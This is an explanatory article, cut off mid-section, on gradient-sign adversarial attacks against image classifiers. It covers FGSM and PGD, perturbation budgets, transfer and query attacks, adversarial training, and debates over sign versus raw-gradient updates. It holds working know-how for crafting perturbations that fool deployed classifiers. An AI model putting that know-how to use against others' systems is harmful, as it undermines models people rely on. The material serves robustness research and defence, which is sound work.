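# Gradient-sign attacks, the curvature of the loss, and why adversarial perturbations transfer or fail

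## What is a gradient attack, and what does it mean for a model to be robust?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, a change too faint for a person to notice makes the model assign a photograph to an unrelated class. A gradient attack uses calculus to compute how the model's error would respond to a small change in each input value, then changes the values to increase the error. A gradient-sign attack uses only whether increasing each value would raise or lower the error, and moves every value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the error.

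### The classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each). The loss measures how badly the model does on one labelled input. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The loss L(θ, x, y) depends on the model's weights θ, the input x and the correct label y.

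Training and attacking a model both use derivatives of this function. Training holds the data fixed and computes the weight gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, averaged over a batch of examples. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and computes the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image. If the entry for a pixel's red value is positive, slightly increasing that value raises the loss. The attack uses these entries to change the image in a direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the algorithm that computes weight gradients during training, computes the input gradient just as efficiently.

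"Loss surface" here means the loss as a function of the input, with the weights fixed. The loss as a function of the weights is a different surface, and the two can change in opposite ways. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) argues theoretically that, for logistic regression, training on perturbed inputs flattens the loss over the data but sharpens it over the weights, with sharpness measured by the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to normalised weights. Researchers study the weight surface mainly to understand generalisation. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that a flatter weight surface goes with a smaller gap between robustness on training data and on test data, and *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) interprets flatness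 the same way. Neither result describes how the loss changes with the input, which is what an attacker needs to know.

### Perturbations and the budget

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each input value, and the attacked input is x + δ. The max norm of δ, written ‖δ‖∞, is the size of the largest change, ignoring sign. An attack with budget ε must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why budgets come in units of 1/255 of the range. If a pixel's red value is 100, a budget of 4/255 lets the attack move it anywhere from 96 to 104, a budget of 8/255 from 92 to 108, and a budget of 16/255 from 84 to 116. These shifts are at most 1.6, 3.1 and 6.3 per cent of the full range. The cap applies to each value separately and does not limit how many values change. An attack on a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 can shift all 3,072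 values by the full budget, producing a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74 (on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1).

A reasonable budget depends on the images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of image classifiers, set it at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These thresholds came from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same under every permitted perturbation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) noted that an attacker who may move each value by more than half the range can turn any image into a uniform grey, and no classifier could withstand that attack. A claim of robustness is therefore meaningful only with a stated budget. Even then, its scope is narrow. Croce and colleagues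 call resistance to small perturbations of this kind necessary but not sufficient, since it doesn't cover rotations or shifts in colour.

Two attacks recur in almost all of the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient by +1 or −1 (or 0, where the entry is zero), so the step spends the whole budget on practically every value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, computes the gradient afresh at each new point, and clips the result back into the budget after every step:

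xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

In their hardest CIFAR-10 test, Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces them to work that included 2004 studies of linear spam filters. It credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that gradient-based optimisation could produce adversarial examples efficiently.

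Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the perturbation of smallest Euclidean length that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and solved the problem approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses gradients. They succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a range of photographs as ostriches, with changes that are hard to see. The direction of a perturbation mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable and the classifier still right about half the time, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero.

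More surprisingly, these perturbations also caused errors in other networks, though the effect was weak unless they were enlarged. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in half and trained separate networks on each half. Perturbations just large enough to fool one network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, caused an error rate of only 5.9 per cent on a network of the same shape trained on the other half, against 2.4 per cent for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43 per cent, while noise of that size caused an error rate of only 2.7 per cent.

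Biggio, Corona and colleagues approached the subject from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013). Their classifiers separated malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords, and their attacker could add keywords but not remove them. By using gradient descent on the classifier's score, the attacker could almost always get a malicious file past a linear classifier with five to ten added keywords. The researchers then tested an attacker who had no access to the classifier and instead trained a substitute on 100 files, a fifth the size of the original training set, labelled by querying the real system. The success rate of the basic attack fell only slightly. Neural networks looked much harder to evade, though largely because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient did not show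 which changes would help. This was an early case of what researchers now call gradient masking.

### What the attacker can see

Biggio and colleagues called their two settings perfect and limited knowledge. An attack with perfect knowledge is now usually called a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients. NIST defines the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and explains that assuming such a knowledgeable attacker tests a system against the worst case.

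An attacker without the model's gradients has two main options. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they control, and tries it on the target, the model they want to fool. In a query attack, the attacker sends altered inputs to the target itself and learns from its answers. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient from small differences between them; if it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some attacks combine the two approaches. The PDF attacker queried the target to label the surrogate's training data, and *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested BASES, a method that keeps reweighting a group of surrogates according to the target's responses.

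An attack can do much more damage when it uses the gradients of the model it targets. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist attacks at 8/255, and it labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. Seven steps of PGD with the model's own gradients reduced this to 50.0 per cent. Images made with the same seven steps on an independently trained copy, then transferred to the original, reduced it to 64.2 per cent. Images made on a copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0 per cent.

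### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for models of realistic size, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share of inputs that stay correct under a particular attack. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy because the attack may miss perturbations that cause errors, and a model that only makes those perturbations harder to find will score too well. The same classifier from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1 per cent against FGSM, 50.0 per cent against seven-step PGD and 45.8 per cent against twenty-step PGD.

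To make such figures comparable, Croce and colleagues adopted AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, three that use gradients and one that relies on queries. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four. In April 2026, the leading model on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 93.68 per cent and a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent. A model with only ordinary training had 94.78 per cent and zero. Certified methods give a lower bound on the true robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. For one small network on the leaderboard, this can be proved for 32.24 per cent of images, and 32.64 per cent withstand the attacks, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. The network's clean accuracy is only 44.73 per cent.

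Attack success rate is the share of inputs whose prediction the attack changes. Djilani and colleagues calculate it over all test inputs, while other studies include only those that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model has a clean accuracy of 100 per cent, the success rate is one minus the robust accuracy. Otherwise success rate and robust accuracy can rank models differently, as the following figures show. Models A and B are invented, each with 1,000 test images. The last two rows are for real models that have the same architecture and are next to each other on the leaderboard. The success rate here counts only images that were classified correctly before the attack.

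| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% (900 images) | 60% (600 images) | 300 of 900 = 33.3% |
| B | 75% (750 images) | 57% (570 images) | 180 of 750 = 24.0% |
| Leaderboard, 18th | 93.69% | 63.89% | 31.8% |
| Leaderboard, 19th | 87.50% | 63.38% | 27.6% |

Model A is more robust when measured by robust accuracy, but model B is more robust when measured by attack success rate. A model's ordinary mistakes lower its robust accuracy, as do the mistakes the attack causes, so this measure is useful to someone who has to rely on the model. Attack success rate isolates the effect of the attack, which makes it suitable for comparing attacks, but it can make a model look robust even if it gets little right without an attack.

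### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training of the model. Mądry and colleagues state its aim as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding, for fixed weights, the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss on one example. FGSM and PGD both solve it approximately. The outer part is the problem of finding the weights that minimize this worst-case loss on average over the data (E stands for the average). Ordinary training has only the outer part, with δ fixed at zero.

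Training alternates between the two gradients. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget, ran seven steps of PGD with the input gradient, and then updated the weights with the weight gradient at the perturbed images. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, this update lowers the worst-case loss if the function is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for a typical network, so the evidence for the method is experimental. The loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training, and when the researchers restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a test image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Gradient search is therefore unlikely to find a much worse perturbation, though one could still exist.

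The method multiplies the computation several times because it runs seven attack steps for every update, and small networks trained this way sometimes learned only to predict one fixed class. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2 per cent with ordinary training and 87.3 per cent with adversarial training. Replacing PGD with a single FGSM step removes most of the extra computation, but that step comes close to the inner maximum only where the loss is nearly linear across the whole budget.

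## Why does the attack follow the sign of the gradient?

FGSM uses the sign of each gradient entry and discards its size, which measures how strongly the loss responds to that input value. Under a max-norm budget, these sizes do not affect the best single step as long as the loss is close to linear over the step. The case for using the sign is weaker over several steps, and since 2021 a number of researchers have tried to replace the sign function.

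### The best single step

Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL at the original image. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

where g·δ is the sum g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while every entry of δ stays between −ε and ε. Because the max norm limits each entry separately, the attacker can choose each one without regard to the others. The term gᵢδᵢ cannot exceed ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ is ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. The best perturbation and its gain are therefore

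δ = ε · sign(g), with g·δ = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

The sum of absolute values ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of the gradient. The size of gᵢ determines how much the loss increases when value i moves, but not how far to move it, because changing one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

For an input with four values, gradient g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.05) and a budget of ε = 0.1 per value, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). It raises the linear estimate of the loss by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.085. Shrinking g until its largest entry equals the budget gives the step (0.1, −0.04, 0.02, −0.01), which raises the estimate by only 0.0605 because three of the four values move less than the budget allows.

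A step along g gains more than the sign step if both have the same Euclidean length. The sign step has length 0.2, and g scaled to that length is (0.182, −0.073, 0.036, −0.018), which would gain 0.11. However, its first entry exceeds the budget of 0.1, and clipping that entry to 0.1 cuts the gain to 0.069. Scaling g up further before clipping raises the gain again, and twice g, clipped at 0.1, is exactly the sign step.

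### Other budgets, other steps

The attack follows the sign of the gradient because it limits the max norm of δ, and limiting a different norm gives a different step. For any norm ‖·‖, the largest value of g·δ over all perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is ε‖g‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. The L1 and max norms are duals of each other, and the Euclidean (L2) norm is its own dual. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for minimisation, so an attacker, who maximises, reverses the direction. The table applies the general result to the four-value example.

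| Limit on δ | Best step | Gain | Step in the example (ε = 0.1) | Gain in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | ε · sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.085 |
| L2 norm | ε · g/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ | (0.091, −0.036, 0.018, −0.009) | 0.055 |
| L1 norm | Whole budget on the largest entry of g | ε‖g‖∞ | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.050 |

The same ε permits perturbations of very different sizes under the three norms, so the gains can't be used to rank them. For a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation that changes every value by the full max-norm budget has about 55 times the Euclidean length allowed by an L2 budget of the same ε. The table shows that the gradient is the direction of steepest ascent only when the size of a step is measured by its Euclidean length. Under the L1 norm, the best attack changes a single value (if two entries of g tie for the largest magnitude, any split of the budget between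 them does equally well). Under the max norm, if an entry of g is exactly zero, any allowed value of the corresponding δᵢ does equally well, and setting it to zero is a convention.

Sign steps are also used to train models, partly to reduce communication between machines, which isn't a concern for an attacker. According to Leplat and colleagues, they first became prominent in stochastic and distributed optimisation, where they cope well with noisy gradients and let machines that share a training job send only one bit per gradient entry.

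### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same calculation to explain how an imperceptible perturbation can have such a large effect. Suppose a linear classifier computes a score w·x from an image stored with 8 bits per colour value. The format discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so the classifier should ignore any perturbation whose entries are all below that size. Yet the perturbation ε · sign(w) changes the score by ε‖w‖₁. If w has n entries with an average magnitude of m, the change is εmn, which grows with n even though the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

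Suppose all 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image have magnitude 0.01 and the budget is 8/255. Each pixel value then contributes about 0.0003 to the change in the score, and the sign perturbation shifts the score by 0.96 in total. A perturbation with entries of the same size but random signs typically shifts it by about 0.017, some 55 times less, because most of the contributions cancel. The shift from the sign perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs n only if the average weight magnitude m stays the same. If the weights shrink as 1/√n, it grows as √n.

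Goodfellow and colleagues also observed this cancellation in training. A network they trained on images with random ±ε noise still misclassified 86.2 per cent of FGSM examples, only slightly fewer than the 89.4 per cent for the same kind of network trained without noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Researchers had previously attributed this vulnerability to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Designers favour components such as rectified linear units, which output either zero or their input unchanged, because nearly linear models are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues also used the argument to explain transfer, proposing that separately trained models learn similar linear functions.

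### An exact case, and the first results on networks

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is no approximation. With labels y of +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), which depends on the input only through the score w·x + b and rises whenever y times the score falls. The input gradient is a positive number times −y·w. Its length changes from one input to another, but for a given label its sign pattern is −y·sign(w) everywhere. A step of ε in that direction lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, and no perturbation within the budget can lower it further. The highest loss that an attacker can cause is therefore

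log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

This formula solves the inner problem of adversarial training exactly, without a search. It resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, but here the penalty is inside the exponential and fades once the model classifies an example by a wide margin. With more than two classes, the formula is no longer exact, because each class has its own weight vector and usually no single perturbation opposes them all.

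Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it had an error rate of 1.6 per cent. An FGSM step of 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99 per cent. The perturbation was one fixed pattern, added or subtracted depending on the digit, and a person would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

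On all ten digits, a linear (softmax) classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the perturbed images at the same budget. A maxout network, a nonlinear model whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15 per cent at a budget of 0.1, on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

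These figures are from 2014 and come from undefended networks. The budget for digits was also large, at about 64/255. The researchers justified it by noting that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, and that people can still read the perturbed digits easily.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" took the success of such a crude method as evidence that the networks behave almost linearly. Using the sign was not essential, because rotating the input by a small angle towards the gradient also reliably produced adversarial examples. High error rates also don't show that the linear estimate was accurate over the whole step, because its accuracy depends on the curvature of the loss.

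### From one step to many

A single step often fails on images where several smaller steps succeed. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, using its own gradients and a budget of 16/255. One FGSM step succeeded on 49.2 per cent of the images, while ten sign steps of 1.6/255, with a new gradient computed before each, succeeded on 99.6 per cent.

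The ten-step attack was iterated FGSM (I-FGSM), which starts at the original image and takes T steps of size ε/T. The steps add up to at most ε, so they stay within the budget without clipping. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget and lets the attacker choose the step size, so it has to clip. In I-FGSM, a value reaches its limit only if the corresponding gradient entry keeps the same sign at every step. PGD with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255 can move a value from one limit to the other in eight steps, so the attack can recover from a bad starting point. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong PGD attack may need an iteration limit in the thousands to accurately estimate a model's robustness.

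In this setting, the derivation shows that the sign step is the best move when no value may change by more than α in the current step. But the attacker chooses that limit, since the budget restricts only the total change. Taking the best available step each time may not lead to the best point within the budget.

Even on a perfectly linear loss, an attacker who takes repeated gradient steps can reach the same perturbation as the sign step, only more slowly. In the four-value example, suppose the attacker repeatedly adds 0.2 × g and clips each value of the perturbation at 0.1. The first value reaches the limit after one step, the second after three, the third after five and the fourth after ten. The gain after seven steps is 0.0835, compared with 0.085 for one sign step, and after ten steps the two perturbations are identical.

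### Signed and raw gradients on a robust model

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, tested whether PGD needs the sign at all. Their main experiment attacked a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, within a budget of 8/255, using three update rules:

- Signed PGD: δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g))
- Raw PGD: δ ← clip(δ + α · g)
- Unclipped raw method: u ← u + α · g, where g is the gradient at x + clip(u)

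In the unclipped method, the variable u can exceed the budget during the attack. The attack computes each gradient at a clipped copy of u, and clips u itself only at the end. The table shows the accuracy remaining after one, three and seven steps, and the share of pixel values that had reached the limit by the end.

| Update | 1 step | 3 steps | 7 steps | Values at the limit after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
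| Signed PGD | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw PGD | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Unclipped raw method | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

Signed PGD is behind after the first step, but this does not contradict the derivation. Signed PGD started from a random point while the other two started from the original image, and the researchers had tuned every step size for the final result. By the seventh step, signed PGD has overtaken raw PGD.

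Yang and colleagues attribute raw PGD's weakness to clipping. If a pixel value may change by at most 0.1 and a strong gradient in the first step would move it by 0.5, raw PGD clips the change and stores 0.1. A weak gradient that contributes −0.06 in the next step then reduces the stored change to 0.04, largely cancelling the strong one. The unclipped method instead stores u, the sum of all the scaled gradients so far. In this case u falls from 0.5 to 0.44, and the image still receives the full change of 0.1. A brief reversal therefore does not cancel many steps in one direction. The four-value example also shows a second weakness of raw PGD, which is that values with small gradients hardly move. Many of them were still close to zero after seven steps. Signed PGD avoids this problem, and clipping does not make it lose gradient magnitudes because it uses only the signs.

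The researchers also give a theorem for a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. It bounds the gain from each step by an expression that grows with the change in the perturbation. They conclude that signed PGD succeeds because it moves more pixel values further. However, an upper bound permits larger gains from larger changes but does not guarantee them. Their results also count against a simple version of the explanation, since the unclipped method did the most damage even though it left fewer values at the limit than signed PGD.

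All these differences are small. Dropping the sign from PGD weakened the attack by 1.35 percentage points, and the unclipped method improved on signed PGD by 0.31 points, or about 31 of the 10,000 test images. In 19 further comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the unclipped method beat signed PGD 17 times and tied twice, by margins of up to 1.15 points. Raw PGD beat signed PGD in four of the 19. The gap between signed PGD and the unclipped method narrowed with more steps. Replacing the first two steps of a 100-step attack from AutoAttack with the unclipped update lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 0.33 points.

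The sign has a practical advantage that these figures don't show. A sign step of size α always moves a pixel value by α, whatever the scale of the gradient, so the attacker can set a sensible step size directly from the budget. Yang and colleagues searched seven step sizes between 0.2ε and 2ε for signed PGD, but they had to search from 1 to 30,000 and beyond for the raw gradient because its entries are tiny. An attacker who can't run that search for every new model has good reason to keep the sign.

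### The case against the sign

Critics of the sign usually begin with the angle between g and sign(g). Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, give its cosine for a gradient with D non-zero entries:

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√D · ‖g‖₂)

The cosine between the gradient and its sign is 1 if all D entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, and approaches 1/√D if one entry dwarfs the rest. If the entries follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, their average magnitude is √(2/π) times their standard deviation, so in high dimension the cosine is about 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees. Real gradients can be more uneven. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports an average cosine of 0.64, or about 50 degrees, over 1,000 images from an ImageNet-style test set.

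For two steps of equal Euclidean length, the first-order gain along sign(g) divided by the gain along g equals the cosine of the angle between them. In the four-value example, this is 0.085/0.11 = 0.77. Cheng and colleagues therefore replace sign(g) with g scaled to the same Euclidean length. Comparing steps of equal length is fair early in a ten-step attack, because each step is much smaller than the budget and few values have reached their limits. The step along g then gains more, by a factor of 1.56 if the cosine is 0.64. Once many values reach their limits, clipping turns the step away from g and the proof no longer applies. For that phase, the researchers argue only qualitatively that the clipped gradient should still be closer to g than sign(g) is. A second version of their method uses an adjustable scale to balance step length against the amount of clipping.

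The staircase method of Zhang and colleagues keeps the signs but restores some information about size. At each step it sorts the gradient entries by magnitude into equal-sized groups, 64 in the main experiments, and multiplies each sign by its group's weight. The weights rise from 1/64 for the smallest entries to 127/64 for the largest, with an average of 1. With four groups, the four-value example would receive weights of 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25, and the cosine with g would rise from 0.77 to 0.96. On the ImageNet-style images, the method raised the cosine from 0.64 to 0.84.

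Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, avoid the sorting, which they consider too slow. Their method takes the logarithm of each entry's magnitude, standardises the results across the image, maps them to a fixed range and restores the signs. They illustrate the problem with a gradient of (0.8, 10⁻⁸), which the sign function turns into (1, 1), although (1, 0) would be much closer. Their rescaling gives (1.46, 0.54). The example makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because standardising two numbers preserves only their order, so a gradient of (0.8, 0.4) would give the same result.

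Under a max-norm budget, the best point for a linear loss is the corner ε · sign(g), and a step along g that fits within the budget raises the loss less, so a large angle to g is not in itself a defect. Moving the second value in Han's example by the full amount gains almost nothing, but it doesn't reduce how far the first value can move. Non-sign methods can do better only if something other than the direction of g matters. For instance, a tiny gradient entry may change sign after the next step, or have the opposite sign in the model that the attacker wants to fool. Zhang and colleagues accept a version of this point. They do not aim for a cosine of 1 because, they argue, the target's gradient only resembles the surrogate's, and following the surrogate too closely would widen the gap.

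In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, dropping the sign improved transfer to other models. Against the model whose gradients it used, their attack succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time with or without the sign. When they transferred perturbations from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, a related image classifier, the sign-based I-FGSM succeeded on 29.4 per cent of images, the fixed-scale non-sign version on 41.9 per cent and the adjustable version on 48.7 per cent. However, they chose the adjustable scale by comparing success rates on the target models, which an attacker without access to the target could not do. The advantage also shrank when they started from MI-FGSM, a stronger attack that follows the sign of a decaying sum of past gradients. The adjustable version then gained 3.3 percentage points on average across undefended targets, and the fixed-scale version gained nothing noticeable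 because clipping affected most pixels.

Raw gradients do not automatically improve transfer. Yang and colleagues transferred ten-step perturbations from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, another ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 16/255. Signed PGD succeeded on 77.6 per cent of images, raw PGD on 42.8 per cent and the unclipped method on 81.1 per cent. How clipping was handled mattered far more here than in the white-box test.

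### Steps that never shrink

A second objection is that sign steps can keep overshooting a maximum. Since sign(gᵢ) equals gᵢ/|gᵢ|, a sign step of size α equals an ordinary gradient step of size α/|gᵢ|, chosen separately for each value. As the attack approaches a maximum, gᵢ goes to zero and this effective step size grows without limit, whereas standard convergence proofs need step sizes that shrink. Suppose the loss peaks when a pixel value has changed by 0.03, and the attack starts at zero with α = 0.02. It moves to 0.02, then to 0.04, then back to 0.02, and never gets closer than 0.01 to the peak. This problem affects only values whose best position is inside the budget, because if the loss keeps rising all the way to the limit, clipping holds the value there.

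In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) attribute a puzzling result to this behaviour. When they transferred I-FGSM perturbations from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, the success rate fell from 37.1 per cent with two steps to 15.5 per cent with twenty. Their remedy tracks the effective step size for each pixel value and never lets it grow. They prove that MI-FGSM with this change converges at a rate of 1/√T if the loss is concave, which a network's loss need not be. The change raised MI-FGSM's transfer success on Inception-v3 from 36.3 to 41.3 per cent, while white-box success stayed at 100 per cent. It also made MEF, one of the strongest existing attacks, less successful against two vision transformers (on one of them, success fell from 65.3 to 58.7 per cent).

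Overshooting probably does not explain the fall from 37.1 to 15.5 per cent. I-FGSM usually sets the step size to α = ε/T, so each step of a twenty-step attack is a tenth as long as each step of a two-step attack, which should reduce overshooting. Wang and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's poor transfer to overfitting, where the perturbation comes to depend on peculiarities of the surrogate. If so, extra steps reduce transfer because they maximise the surrogate's loss too well. We cannot tell the two explanations apart from transfer rates alone.

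Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) describe signed and adaptive steps as members of one family in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, an earlier paper from the group behind the decaying-step method. They show that dividing each gradient entry by the square root of its current square gives signed PGD, while dividing it by the root of its average square over all past steps gives AdaGrad, a well-known training algorithm. Their own attack applies AdaGrad's scaling to momentum and, like the decaying-step method, has a convergence proof for well-behaved losses.

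Signed descent can still converge, and the constant step size seems to be the reason when it doesn't. Leplat and colleagues cite proofs that it converges quickly on strongly convex functions if the step size is scaled appropriately. They also propose a variant that reduces the movement of any coordinate whose gradient changes sign twice in a row.

### Sign and non-sign updates in recent tests

Comparisons across papers are unreliable because each paper uses its own surrogates, targets and baselines. In 2026, Wang and colleagues ran many transfer attacks under one protocol. They computed perturbations on ResNet-50 for 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, and tested them on 13 models and defences. The averages below include ResNet-50 itself.

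| Attack | Update | Other ingredients | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Sign | None | 27.7% |
| Staircase | Weighted sign | None | 31.4% |
| MI-FGSM | Sign | Momentum | 38.3% |
| AI-FGTM | Smooth tanh function | Adaptive momentum | 36.3% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | Adaptive step without the sign | Adaptive momentum | 39.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | Sign | Momentum, gradients at nearby points | 52.7% |
| SMI-FGRM (Han and colleagues) | Rescaled gradient | Momentum, gradients at nearby points | 53.9% |

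Among attacks with similar ingredients, those that replace the sign with something else score between 2.0 points lower and 3.7 points higher. Even these differences are only partly due to the update, since AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM also change the momentum, and the last two attacks sample nearby points in different ways. By contrast, MI-FGSM gains 14.4 points when it keeps the sign and also uses gradients from nearby points. Wang and colleagues note that the newer AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM fail to beat the older VMI-FGSM, and treat this as evidence of unfair comparisons in the field. OPS has the benchmark's best result, an average of 91.2 per cent. It averages gradients over many random transformations and perturbations of the image, and still finishes each iteration with a sign step.

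A clearer drawback of using the sign may be that it makes the perturbation more visible. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* that gradient attacks push a large share of pixel values to the limit, which leaves coloured speckle and ringing around edges. They replace the final sign step with a gradient step that includes a penalty on the largest change to any value. To compute the penalty, they use the dual-norm relation in reverse, writing the max norm of δ as the largest value of z·δ over all vectors z with an L1 norm of at most 1.

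With the new step, success rates stayed the same or rose across seven existing attacks at a budget of 16/255, while a standard measure of perceived difference from the original image improved by 17 per cent on average. A smaller budget would also make perturbations less visible, so the researchers varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255. At equal success rates, perturbations made with the new step were still harder to see than those from the original attacks.

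## How does curvature decide whether a gradient step works?

The argument for the sign step treats the input gradient as constant across the perturbation budget. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, and curvature measures how quickly. Where the loss is strongly curved, a step in the direction that looked best at the original image can lower the loss.

### The loss to second order

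Write s for sign(g), and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which gradient entry i changes as input value j moves. For an FGSM step,

L(x + εs) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² sᵀHs

The linear estimate of the gain in loss is ε‖g‖₁. The sum of sᵢHᵢⱼsⱼ over all pairs of input values, sᵀHs, is the rate at which the slope changes along the sign direction. If it is positive, the loss gets steeper and rises more than the linear estimate. If it is negative, the slope flattens and may turn downwards. The linear estimate grows in proportion to ε and the curvature term in proportion to ε², so curvature matters more for longer steps.

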